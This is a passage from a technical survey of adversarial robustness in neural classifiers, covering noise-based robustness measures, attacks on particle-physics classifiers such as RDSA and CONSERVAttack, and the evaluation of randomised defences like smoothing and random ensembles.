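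Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative. It is lower than the estimates for standard noise, but it isn't a proven lower limit, because the search can miss worse distributions, as it did for a ResNet-18. Mixtures that can depend on an image's content include all those that ignore it, so allowing this dependence can't raise the lowest possible robustness. Yet the search found a robustness of 84.17% with noise that depends on content and 73.25% with noise that is the same for every image. Noise that depends only on the class gave 64.88%, well below the 76% in the table.

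The estimate also depends on the network that extracts image features for the mixture. Each classifier in the table used its own features, and ResNet-50 scored more than ten points higher than ResNet-18. When both used ResNet-18's features, the gap shrank to under four points. The learned figures, like robust accuracy measured under an attack, are best read as upper limits that a better search could lower.

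The 64.88% figure also describes a disturbance that depends on the object's correct class, unlike dust or sensor noise. Noise that is the same for every image is a more plausible model of a faulty sensor, but the learned pattern still comes from a search for noise that causes errors. Evidence from real sensors would be needed to establish whether anything like it occurs.

### A limit on squared error

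Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure the size of errors under noise instead of counting them. Their method is black-box and also works for networks that predict quantities. It adds normal noise to the numeric inputs of a whole test set, scaled to the spread of each input, and computes the mean squared error of the predictions. The robustness value $\theta$ is the smallest limit that this error respects with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

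$$\theta = \min\{t : P(\mathrm{MSE} \le t) \ge 1-\alpha\}$$

They use $\alpha = 0.05$ and estimate $\theta$ by repeated random draws. Smaller values mean greater robustness.

For classifiers, the Brier score replaces the squared error. It is half the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and a list that has 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A prediction that assigns probability 1 to a wrong class scores 1. With two classes, lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.51 to 0.49 makes the prediction wrong but raises the score only from 0.240 to 0.260.

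A limit on the Brier score therefore gives only a rough idea of how many answers are wrong. An average of 0.05 could come from 5% completely wrong predictions and 95% perfect ones, or from a classifier that gives every correct class a probability of 0.78 and makes no errors. A wrong answer always scores at least 0.25, so the share of wrong answers can't exceed four times the average. On 1,000 MNIST images without noise, Levene and Harris's network had a Brier score of 0.0137, which would allow an error rate of up to 5.5%, but its actual error rate was 2.1%.

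The averaging also hides rare failures. If each of 1,000 images gets its own noise, the random variations largely cancel, and the 95% limit is at most about 0.03 above the average score. An error that occurs once in a million draws barely changes the average or the limit. The measure is therefore more useful for forecasting typical accuracy under noisy measurements than for finding dangerous exceptions.

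Levene and Harris vary the noise from zero to one standard deviation of each input in steps of 0.01 and plot $\theta$ against it. This thoroughly tests how $\theta$ depends on noise strength, but only for normal noise that is independent between inputs. One of their datasets describes cell nuclei by 30 measurements, including radius and area. Independent noise can raise the radius and lower the area of the same nucleus, so part of the curve may reflect combinations of measurements that no real nucleus would have.

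## A comparison on particle-physics data

Physicists train the classifiers that sort particle collisions on simulated data, then use them on real collisions. If the simulation is slightly wrong, a classifier may make errors on real data that never showed up in its tests. Although nobody tries to deceive these classifiers, physicists attack them on simulated data to get some idea of how much a small discrepancy could worsen their performance.

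### Errors that standard checks can miss

In a typical search, physicists look for a rare process, the signal, among far more common ones, the background. They first compare simulation with measurement in a control region, where they expect almost no signal, and look at the signal region only after settling the analysis. They compare histograms of single features, such as energy, and correlations between pairs of features. A network with dozens of inputs may depend on relations among many features at once, which these comparisons don't cover.

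Pythia and Herwig, two standard programs that model jets (the narrow sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce), give different results. In *Enhancing generalization in high energy physics using white-box adversarial attacks* (2024), the background jets from Herwig have a broader mass distribution than those from Pythia, with a peak at a higher value. Physicists often treat the difference between two such programs as the uncertainty. Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, doubt that one such difference can cover every way a simulation might be wrong.

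They showed the problem on simulated jets, with a classifier that separates jets from Z bosons (the signal) from ordinary jets (the background). They trained a second network to alter the jets slightly, so that signal jets looked like background while the mass and momentum of each background jet barely changed. The altered jets passed the usual checks in the control region. For example, the $\chi^2$ statistic for jet mass was 37.8 with 40 degrees of freedom, about what chance alone would give.

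However, the expected significance of a discovery fell by about 25%. This significance is $S/\sqrt{B}$, where $S$ and $B$ are the numbers of signal and background events the classifier selects. It fell by about 15% for a simpler network that used only four summary features of each jet, though that network was a weaker classifier to begin with.

### Redrawing features from their histograms

The Random Distribution Shuffle Attack (RDSA) disturbs the relations between features and leaves each feature's own histogram almost unchanged. Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, describe it as follows:

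1. Build a fine histogram of every feature over the whole dataset.
2. For each event, pick a set number of features at random.
3. Replace each of them with a value drawn from its histogram, regardless of the other features.
4. Query the classifier, and stop if the predicted class has changed.
5. Otherwise redraw the same features and try again, up to 100 times in the tests.

RDSA needs no gradient, like Square Attack, but unlike Square Attack it makes each try independently of earlier ones, so the formula for restarts applies. If each redraw of an event has a 2% chance of changing the classifier's answer, the attack succeeds within 100 tries 87% of the time. RDSA can therefore have a high success rate even against a classifier that gives the same answer for 98% of redrawn events. It is close to a random noise test that runs until it finds an error, with noise that looks realistic when each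 feature is viewed separately.

Stopping at the first error can also distort the histograms. Suppose 90% of events are background, with a feature equal to 0, and 10% are signal, with the feature equal to 1. If the classifier uses only this feature, RDSA redraws it for each background event until it gets a 1, which almost always happens within 100 tries, and for each signal event until it gets a 0. About 90% of events then have a 1, because the attack draws from the correct histogram but keeps only the values that cause an error. If the classes were equally common, the two changes would cancel out.

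Flek and colleagues measure such shifts with the Jensen–Shannon distance. For histograms $p$ and $q$ with midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}{2}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 0.83 for histograms that don't overlap. In the example above it is 0.61. If half of all events lie in the lower half of a histogram, raising that share to 64% gives a distance of 0.10, and raising it to 51.4% gives 0.01.

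### Results on six tasks

Flek and colleagues tested RDSA on two physics tasks and four others. They also added its adversarial examples to deliberately small training sets and measured performance on unaltered test data. They compared the results with those from LowProFool, a gradient attack that keeps the change to each event small, and from CTGAN and TVAE, two networks that generate artificial data.

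| Task | Inputs | Inputs open to redrawing | Effect of adding RDSA examples to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs bosons against background | 8 | 8 | Almost every method made results worse |
| Jets from top quarks against jets from W bosons | 87 | 87 | Better than LowProFool, similar to CTGAN |
| Rain tomorrow in Australia | 21 | 9 | Almost every method made results worse |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 560 | Similar to LowProFool, better than CTGAN and TVAE |
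| Human activity from phone sensors | 561 | 548 | Similar to LowProFool, better than CTGAN and TVAE |
| Deaths in intensive care | 153 | 33 | Small gain, less than with LowProFool |

On all six tasks, the success rate (which both this study and the next one call the fooling ratio) rose with the number of redrawn features. The average distance between the original and altered histograms was around 0.01 for the two physics tasks. For the rain forecasts, it ranged from about 0.01 to 0.1 and grew as the attack redrew more features. Flek and colleagues suspect that this was due to class imbalance, which could act as in the example above, and to features with few distinct values. For the intensive-care task, the distance fell to around 0.01 as the number of redrawn features rose, perhaps because each feature then needed a less extreme value.

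LowProFool reached similar fooling ratios on the 87-input jet classifier but changed some histograms drastically. Its average distances were typically two to ten times RDSA's. Saala, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*, compared an early version of RDSA with PGD on the same kind of jet classifier. A $\chi^2$ test on the feature distributions gave a p-value of 0 at all eight PGD strengths, so it would have exposed the attack every time.

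These comparisons favour RDSA because they measure the property it is designed to preserve, whereas LowProFool and PGD limit the change to each event. RDSA would do badly on a check of the correlation matrix, since the correlations between features disappear when it redraws all of them.

### Limiting changes to distributions and correlations

CONSERVAttack tries to pass both checks. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, use the sign of the loss gradient, as PGD does, to choose a direction for each feature of an event. The attack lists candidate changes in that direction, usually at even spacing, and calculates how each would affect the whole dataset. It then picks the candidate with the lowest cost

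$$\alpha D + \beta \Delta_F, \qquad \Delta_F = \frac{\|C_{\text{adv}} - C_{\text{clean}}\|_F}{\|C_{\text{clean}}\|_F}$$

$C_{\text{clean}}$ and $C_{\text{adv}}$ are the correlation matrices before and after the attack, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If every candidate would shift the distributions or correlations by more than a set limit, the attack leaves the feature unchanged. It makes ten passes over the data and, by default, stops changing an event once the event fools the classifier.

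Changing one value moves one event between two histogram bins and affects only one feature's correlations. The attack therefore updates the bin counts and correlations for each candidate, because recalculating them from the full dataset would be slow.

Bechtle and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds to separate Higgs events from background using 30 features, and attacked each one. The average fooling ratio was 0.89. The distance $D$ stayed below 0.02 in nine of the ten runs, and $\Delta_F$ stayed below 0.2. For ten jet classifiers with 87 inputs, the average fooling ratio was 0.675, with $D = 0.045$ and $\Delta_F = 0.182$.

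They also tried a stricter limit based on distance correlation, which is zero only when two features are independent and so also detects non-linear relations. It is much slower to compute, so they generated only 1,000 adversarial test events. The fooling ratio was noticeably lower than with ordinary correlations and the same number of events. Some of the attack's success therefore probably depends on non-linear relations that the usual checks miss.

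### Whether the altered events would pass

Bechtle and colleagues describe the altered events as virtually invisible to standard checks, but note that these two measures have no set threshold for statistical significance. Whether a distance is visible depends on the number of events. When an analyst compares two samples of $N$ events each, a true distance of $D$ adds about $4ND^2$ to the $\chi^2$ statistic. For $D = 0.02$, this is 16 with 10,000 events and 160 with 100,000. In a histogram with 200 bins, chance alone gives a $\chi^2$ of about 199, give or take 20. The analyst would therefore miss the shift in the smaller sample but see it clearly in the larger one, unless they already allowed for a known error of that size.

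The same applies to correlations. With 87 features, a $\Delta_F$ of 0.182 means a typical correlation changed by at least 0.02, and by more if the features were already strongly correlated. The standard error of a correlation near zero is 0.01 with 10,000 events.

Some changes would fail a simpler check because they produce impossible feature values. Of the 30 Higgs features, 13 are calculated from the other 17. One of the 13 is the ratio of two particles' momenta, which are also inputs, so an attack that alters each feature separately can make the ratio disagree with the momenta. It can also make the number of jets, another input, something other than a whole number.

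### Comparing the success rates

| | RDSA | CONSERVAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | None | Signs only |
| Random draws | Choice of features and their new values | None if candidates are evenly spaced |
| Single-feature histograms | Nearly unchanged | Limited change |
| Correlations between pairs | Reduced, or removed entirely | Limited change |
| Fooling ratio is a share of | Events first classified correctly | All events |
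| Spread over runs comes from | Ten attacks on the same network | Ten retrained networks |

Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 events right, and an attack changes its answer on 600 of those 800 and on 100 of the other 200. The fooling ratio is 75% by the first definition and 70% by the second. *MiniFool* (2025), which describes another attack designed for physics, reports that events the classifier first got right and events it first got wrong changed class at different rates.

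CONSERVAttack raises the loss for the true class, so events that were already misclassified normally stay misclassified. If the jet classifiers were right on 85% of events, a fooling ratio of 0.675 over all events would be about 0.79 over the correctly classified ones. By the same reasoning, the Higgs classifiers were right on at least 89% of events. If they were less accurate, the reported ratio probably leaves out some of the events they first got wrong.

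The spreads also measure different things. The spread across ten RDSA runs on one network shows how much the result depends on the random draws. With 10,000 independent events, it can't exceed half a percentage point, however unusual the network is. The spread across ten retrained networks shows how much vulnerability varies between networks of the same design, which matters more to a physicist who has yet to train the final classifier.

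Whether the errors transfer between networks also matters, because a faulty simulation isn't tailored to any particular classifier. Bechtle and colleagues applied the altered Higgs events from each run to all ten networks and got an average fooling ratio of about 0.70. This average includes each network's own adversarial examples, so the ratio for the other nine was slightly lower. The classifiers evidently share weaknesses, and a simulation error could affect all of them.

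### When the event itself has changed

A person can see that an altered photograph of a peacock still shows a peacock, but can't tell from 87 redrawn numbers which particle produced a jet. Suppose two features are each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and their signs are equal in signal events and opposite in background events, so a perfect classifier only has to compare the signs. If RDSA redraws the second feature of $(1, 1)$, the result is $(1, -1)$ half the time. The event is now background by definition and the classifier correctly labels it as such, but RDSA counts the changed label as a success. After 100 tries, its fooling ratio against a perfect classifier is practically 100%.

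Preserving correlations doesn't solve this. Suppose three such features have a product of $+1$ for signal and $-1$ for background. Flipping the third feature in every event leaves all the histograms and pairwise correlations unchanged but swaps the two classes.

Bechtle and colleagues' own illustration has the same problem. They place signal events in a round cluster with background events in a ring around it, and attack only the background events. The fooling ratio is 0.354, and almost all the successful changes move events into the central cluster. A classifier with access to both original distributions would also label most of those events as signal.

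Physicists can reply that an event's class is the process that produced it, so a badly measured top-quark jet is still a top-quark jet. This is a good defence if the change resembles a plausible error in measurement or simulation, but RDSA can replace a momentum with any other value in the histogram. The jet classifier's inputs list 30 particles in order of momentum, and a redrawn tenth particle may have more momentum than the ninth. Correctly prepared inputs never break this order, so some of the measured weakness may involve inputs that the classifier would never receive.

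The question of labels also affects the results of Colliding with Adversaries, a competition attached to the machine-learning conference ECML-PKDD and held from 23 May to 23 June 2025. One of its two tasks was to build a jet classifier that resists RDSA. The score was the average of the accuracy on clean events and the accuracy on RDSA's adversarial examples. The winning entry, described in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (Stefanopoulos and Voskou, 2025), scored 0.80, with an accuracy of 0.88 on clean events and about 0.72 on adversarial ones. The runner-up scored 0.02 less.

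The winning team generated 15 million training examples by redrawing five or ten features at a time, without querying any classifier, and kept the original labels. Random redrawing was therefore enough to win, but a direct comparison with training on successful attacks would be needed to tell whether searching for them helps. The competition rewarded a classifier for giving the original label even if the redrawn event fit the other class better. The 0.72 score therefore partly measures how well the network learned the patterns in RDSA's changes, and even an ideal classifier of real jets might not reach 100%.

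### From a fooling ratio to an uncertainty

Bechtle and colleagues want physicists to use such attacks when they estimate systematic uncertainty, the part of a result's uncertainty that comes from errors in the method and doesn't shrink as more data arrive. They propose the following workflow:

1. Train the classifier on simulated events and attack it with CONSERVAttack.
2. Train a second network, the detector, to tell altered events from clean ones.
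3. Remove the events that the detector flags and recalculate the fooling ratio.
4. Compare this corrected ratio with the uncertainty from known physical sources, and the share of flagged events in real data with the share in simulation.

If the corrected fooling ratio is no larger than the known uncertainty, and the detector flags similar shares of real and simulated collisions, physicists would add no further uncertainty. Otherwise, they should look for a missing cause and consider a larger uncertainty if they find none. On the Higgs task, the detector reduced the fooling ratio to between 0.05 and 0.08. On the jet task, detectors trained only on simulation accepted about as many real collisions as simulated ones. This is some evidence against a gross mismatch between simulation and real data, of the kind the detectors can recognise.

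CONSERVAttack is a heuristic search, so it gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Nachman and Shimmin write that an attack "only provides a lower bound for the upper bound". Bechtle and colleagues nevertheless call the result an estimate of an upper bound on the model's systematic vulnerability.

Using the fooling ratio as an upper limit on the effect of real simulation errors assumes that those errors do no more harm than the attack did. The usual reason is that simulation errors aren't aimed at the classifier, and undirected changes generally do much less damage than directed ones of the same size. That is plausible, but real errors may be larger than the attack allowed or of a different kind. For example, Nachman and Shimmin's attack could not split a particle in two or add new ones, and these processes are especially hard to simulate.

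The size of the limits matters most in the signal region, where physicists can't check the simulation directly. Bechtle and colleagues ran a version of CONSERVAttack that limited changes only in a control region and allowed large ones everywhere else, where the fooling ratio was close to 1. An upper limit for the signal region therefore depends mainly on how large an error physicists consider possible there.

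The assumption is harder to defend once the detector has removed events. The attacks in step 1 target only the classifier, so an attack on both networks together might leave a corrected ratio well above 0.08. A real simulation error might also look nothing like the detector's training examples, and then the detector would not remove the affected events.

Even a true upper limit on the fooling ratio would not be an uncertainty on a physical result. Suppose a classifier selects 50 of 100 signal events and 1,000 of 100,000 background events. If it then misclassifies another 990 background events as signal, the fooling ratio is just under 1%, but $S/\sqrt{B}$ falls from 1.58 to 1.12, a loss of 29%. Comparing a fooling ratio of 0.05 with a 5% physical uncertainty could therefore be badly misleading. Nachman and Shimmin avoid this problem by measuring the change in significance directly.

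*MiniFool* bases its attack on known measurement errors. It looks for a change to the input that moves the classifier's output towards a chosen value and is also likely under the experimental uncertainties, which a single parameter scales up or down. In a test on jets from the CMS experiment at CERN, *MiniFool* found that the classifier got steadily worse as this parameter rose. Physicists can then work out how many times larger than expected the measurement errors would have to be for the attack to change a decision.

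## Classifiers whose own answers are random

So far, only the attack has been random, and the classifier has always given the same answer to the same input. Some classifiers also make random draws, by adding noise to the input, switching off random units, or picking one of several networks for each query. Researchers built many of them as defences, hoping that attackers couldn't target a classifier that keeps changing. Such a classifier may label the same input correctly on one query and incorrectly on another, and the gradient used to build an attack may come from different draws than the next prediction.

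### One success or an average

Suppose a classifier errs on a certain image in 2% of independent queries. The chance of at least one error in 100 queries of the same image is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A spam filter with a similar error rate on a message would give little protection against a spammer who can resend that message and needs to get through only once. An evaluator measuring the error rate on this image should still report 2%.

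One pass over a test set, like a single run of a randomised attack, can't distinguish a classifier that always fails on the same 2% of images from one that fails 2% of the time on each image. After 100 queries per image, the first has still failed on 2% of images, but the second has failed at least once on 87%.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this effect the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They measured it on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds normally distributed noise to $n$ copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, split the results into groups of $n$, and took each group's majority vote as one prediction.

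For comparison, they built a deterministic version that resets the random seed before every prediction, so it always adds the same $n$ noise patterns. As the number of attempts grew, the randomised version became less robust than the deterministic one, even at $n = 100$, the setting in the original defence. A vote over 100 noisy copies can still vary between runs. If a classifier with two classes gets 60% of an image's noisy copies right, the vote is wrong about 2% of the time. With 1,000 copies this falls below one in a billion, but the vote would remain unstable for images closer to a tie.

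Lucas and colleagues state that the chance of surviving $N$ queries never exceeds the deterministic version's accuracy. That holds on average over the choice of seed, but not for every image. In the 2% example, about one seed in 50 would make the classifier get the image wrong every time, and an attacker would then succeed at the first attempt.

### Whether randomness makes these defences strong

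Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD, with full access to the model, against both versions. With about five or more noisy copies per prediction, randomised and deterministic smoothing had the same robust accuracy. A second defence adds noise and then adjusts the image towards images to which its model assigns high likelihood. Fixing the noise in this defence also made almost no difference. They conclude that the strength of these defences comes from voting across the noisy copies and refining the image.

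DiffPure fits this conclusion less well. It adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. Its robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern. Three patterns were enough to match the accuracy with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness remains without randomness, but a loss of 21 points is large. The attack may be able to compute the right gradient for a single pattern but not when the patterns alternate, in which case part of the 88% would reflect a weak attack.

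Randomised smoothing comes with a certificate, which is a proof that, with a stated confidence, no change within a certain distance alters the prediction. The proof relies on fresh noise, so it no longer applies if the noise patterns are fixed and the attacker knows them, because a change then only has to defeat those patterns. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a different guarantee for a majority vote over draws made in advance. With high probability, the vote's error stays close to that of the random classifier if the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of options available to the attacker.

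Fixed answers also make brute-force checks possible. Lucas and colleagues searched small subspaces of one to six dimensions around each image with an evenly spaced grid, random points and PGD. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any of the methods found. On a deterministic defence called k-Winners-Take-All, adversarial examples still existed, but gradients led to them less reliably. Of the vulnerable images that any method found, the grid found 95%, while PGD found 63% with one run and 91% with 20.

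### Averaging gradients over the model's draws

Expectation over transformation (EoT) is the usual way to attack a randomised classifier. At each step, the attack makes $K$ draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ of the model's randomness and follows the average gradient:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(f(x^t, \theta_k), y)$$

Averaging gradients over several draws helps when the individual gradients scatter around a useful direction. Suppose the expected gradient has length 1, and each draw adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of its 3,072 components. The noise then has a length of about 5.5. The cosine between a single gradient and the expected gradient is about 0.18, where 1 would mean the same direction. It rises to 0.63 when 20 draws are averaged and 0.87 with 100. To cross a flat boundary, a straight-line attack would have to travel 5.6 times the shortest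 distance with one draw, 1.6 times with 20 and 1.1 times with 100.

In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer found, as expected, that attacks using more draws lowered accuracy further in networks with random weights, noisy inputs or random dropout of units. PGD gets some of this benefit without EoT, because it makes new draws at every step.

They also show that more attack draws can't remove the mismatch completely. For linear scores, an attack $\delta$ changes the prediction only if its length exceeds

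$$\frac{m_I(x)}{\|\nabla m_I(x)\|_2 \cos\alpha}$$

where $m_I$ is the margin under the draws used for the prediction, and $\alpha$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the direction that lowers this margin fastest. The prediction draws vary, so $\alpha$ stays above zero even if the attacker averages over infinitely many.

Däubener and Fischer count this as an advantage of randomness, but its benefit is easy to overestimate. With linear scores, the average fall in the margin depends only on the average gradient. An attacker who knows that average can lower the mean margin as much as if the classifier were fixed, with averaged weights. Däubener and Fischer's results are consistent with this. When they raised the number of prediction draws from 1 to 100, which should reduce the mismatch, accuracy under attack changed by less than one point in five of six networks and rose by 3.3 points in the sixth.

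Whether an attack should average the losses or the probabilities over random draws depends on how the model answers. If two draws give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average cross-entropy is 1.20, while the cross-entropy of the average probability is 0.69. The gradient of the average cross-entropy gives the draw at 0.1 nine times the weight of the other, although that draw already gives the wrong answer. If the model averages its probabilities before it answers, the attack should therefore use the cross-entropy of the average probability.

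### How averaging misjudged randomised ensembles

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proposed a defence that picks one of several networks at random for each query. It reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack adapted to the defence, compared with 42% for adversarial training. Because there are so few networks, the attack can calculate the expected loss exactly, without sampling noise. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the attack still fails, because a higher expected loss doesn't always mean more errors.

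Two linear classifiers are equally likely to be used, with margins $1 - \delta_1$ and $1 - \delta_2$, and the attacker can make any change $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$ of Euclidean length up to 1.2. The change $(1.2, 0)$ makes the first classifier err and $(0, 1.2)$ makes the second err, so either one cuts the expected accuracy to 50%. PGD on the expected cross-entropy ends at about $(0.85, 0.85)$, where both margins are 0.15 and neither classifier errs. The expected loss is 0.62 there and only 0.56 at $(1.2, 0)$, so PGD correctly maximises the expected loss but does not minimise the expected accuracy.

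Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, works through the networks one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. It adjusts the change to the input enough to fool that network, if possible, and keeps the adjustment if the expected accuracy has not risen. In the example, its first candidate is $(1.2, 0)$. They prove that, for linear classifiers with two classes, ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists and all members classify the original input correctly, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

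Each ensemble has two networks and was trained by Pinot and colleagues' method. The table gives robust accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ for ImageNet and $8/255$ for the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Data | Single network, PGD | Ensemble, PGD on expected loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
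| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The ensembles looked more than ten points better than a single adversarially trained network, but they were worse under ARC, which makes no random draws and was a much stronger attack than PGD. Adding random restarts to PGD did not expose this weakness. With ten restarts, the CIFAR-10 ensemble kept 62.95% accuracy, slightly more than without restarts. Restarts select the change with the highest expected loss, which in the two-classifier example is the harmless one.

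Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested an ensemble that picks at random among three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network withstood about 87% of the adversarial examples built for the others, but the ensemble's accuracy fell to 43.36% under PGD and 14.88% under ARC. Under ARC, an average of about 2.5 of the three networks misclassified each altered input. Examples built for one network may often fail against the others even when a single change would fool all of them.

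### Searching with unreliable answers

When a black-box attacker sees only the predicted class, a single wrong answer can misdirect the search. HopSkipJump, an attack for deterministic classifiers, starts from a misclassified image and uses binary search to find the decision boundary between it and the original. It then queries random points nearby to estimate which way the boundary faces, takes a step and repeats. On an MNIST image the binary search needs about 15 answers. If 5% of answers are wrong, all 15 are right only 46% of the time.

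*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) makes the attack tolerate noise. It assumes that the probability of the correct class follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. It starts with a range of possible positions, slopes and noise levels for the curve and updates their probabilities after each answer. It then queries the point whose answer should give the most information about these values. The search stops when further queries would save no more effort in the next stage than they take.

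The next stage estimates the direction of the boundary. PopSkipJump uses the estimated noise level to calculate how many queries it needs to match the expected accuracy of HopSkipJump without noise. If a share $\nu$ of yes-or-no answers is wrong, it needs $1/(1-2\nu)^2$ times as many queries, other things being equal. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

The table shows the median size of the adversarial changes on MNIST when some answers are replaced with a random wrong class. Smaller changes mean a stronger attack.

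| Wrong answers | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.013 |

At 10% noise, an attack that took the majority of three answers for every query used 2.27 times as many queries as PopSkipJump and still made changes to the input that were twice as large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that published random defences added almost no robustness to this kind of attack. Against a patient attacker, noise mostly increases the number of queries needed, which may still matter if each query is expensive or likely to be noticed.

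### When a random mixture beats its members

Randomness can sometimes help, even though randomised defences have been broken. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) work out when it does. They define a classifier's adversarial risk as the highest probability of error that one allowed change can cause, averaged over inputs. This is the evaluator's measure, and it doesn't count any advantage the attacker gains from repeated attempts.

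For a mixture that picks classifier $h$ with a fixed probability, they prove that

$$R(\text{mixture}) = \text{average of } R(h) - \text{average gap}$$

The gap at an input is the total probability of the members that the attacker could fool separately, minus the largest total probability of members that a single change can fool at once. In the two-classifier example, the gap is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A mixture beats the best classifier available only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and that classifier's risk. In one example, no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an equal mixture of two of the best linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4.

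The formula helps to explain the ensemble results. On CIFAR-10, the first network received about 90% of the queries. If the second network had no robustness and the average gap were zero, the ensemble's robust accuracy would be 90% of the first network's 45.66%, or 41.1%. Under ARC, it was 40.71%. The second network apparently had little robustness, and adding it created almost no gap.

With only two classes, a deterministic classifier can always do at least as well as a random one. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers A, and consider the fixed rule "answer A if $p(x)$ exceeds $t$". The average risk of these rules over all thresholds $t$ between 0 and 1 equals the risk of the random classifier, because the same change to an input is the best attack on every rule. For inputs of class A, this is the change that lowers $p$ most, and for inputs of class B, it is the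 change that raises $p$ most. At least one rule therefore does no worse than the random classifier.

For an equal mixture of two classifiers, there are effectively only two rules: answer A if either member does, or answer A only if both do. Suppose the input in the earlier example belongs to class A. Under the first rule, the attacker must fool both members, which takes a change of length 1.41, more than the allowed 1.2. This rule is weaker on inputs of class B, where fooling one member is enough. The better rule depends on the data. It may not be linear even if both members are, which is how a mixture can beat every linear classifier but not every deterministic one.

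A deterministic combination of classifiers can be more vulnerable than a random mixture of them. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) constructs two linear classifiers whose average is more vulnerable than either, whereas a random mixture is never worse than its worst member. The two-class result also doesn't settle problems with more classes, where *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) finds that randomisation can play a crucial role. Pinot and colleagues had earlier proved that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one, but they restricted the attacker in ways that the two-class result does not.

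An attacker may also choose between several changes at random. This doesn't help against a fixed mixture whose probabilities are known, since the average result can't beat the best single change. It can help if the defender chooses a classifier after learning the attacker's probabilities. In the example, an equal choice between $(1.2, 0)$ and $(0, 1.2)$ makes either classifier err half the time. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) proves that an optimal random attack of this kind needs only a bounded number of different changes. A random starting point serves a different purpose, helping the search find a good change.

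### A 2026 evaluation

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) test a classifier whose own answers are random. The network consists of small rotating units that start in random positions and pull their neighbours into alignment. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. It never trains on adversarial examples.

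They used AutoAttack's random version, which keeps only two forms of Auto-PGD and averages each gradient over 20 draws. All the CIFAR-10 results below use an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack, random version | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts, 5 draws per gradient | 76.10% |
| Examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

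The AutoAttack figure is an average over five trained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. Habibi and colleagues regard Square Attack's weaker result as what one would expect when gradients are informative. For a random classifier, this is weak evidence that they are, because Square Attack keeps a new square only if it gives a lower margin than any recorded so far. One random draw can give an unusually low margin, which causes the attack to reject better squares later.

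The transferred examples are more worrying because an attack on a different network caused more errors than attacks with full access to this one, which is a common sign of misleading gradients. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack's result is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it. They claim a lead of 5.34 points over the previous best random defence, DiffPure at 71.29%. That lead disappears if one uses the 70.59% from the transferred examples, though such examples might lower DiffPure's figure too.

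It is also uncertain how much learning from altered views helps. This training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 64.98% to 76.63%, but accuracy on transferred examples rose only from 67.05% to 70.59%. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from gradients that are harder for the attack to follow. The units can also start in fixed positions, so running the standard AutoAttack on a version that does this would be a useful further test.

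### A protocol for random classifiers

Noisy answers can make an attack look too strong as well as too weak. If an attack checks 500 candidate images, each with a true error rate of 2%, it will almost certainly see at least one error. The candidate that failed may be no worse than the original image. An evaluation can avoid both mistakes as follows:

1. State how many draws the model makes per answer, whether it makes new ones for each query, and whether the attacker knows them. Give the attack and the model separate seeds, so that either can vary while the other stays fixed.
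2. If the model still works with fixed draws, test that version with strong deterministic attacks and a black-box search.
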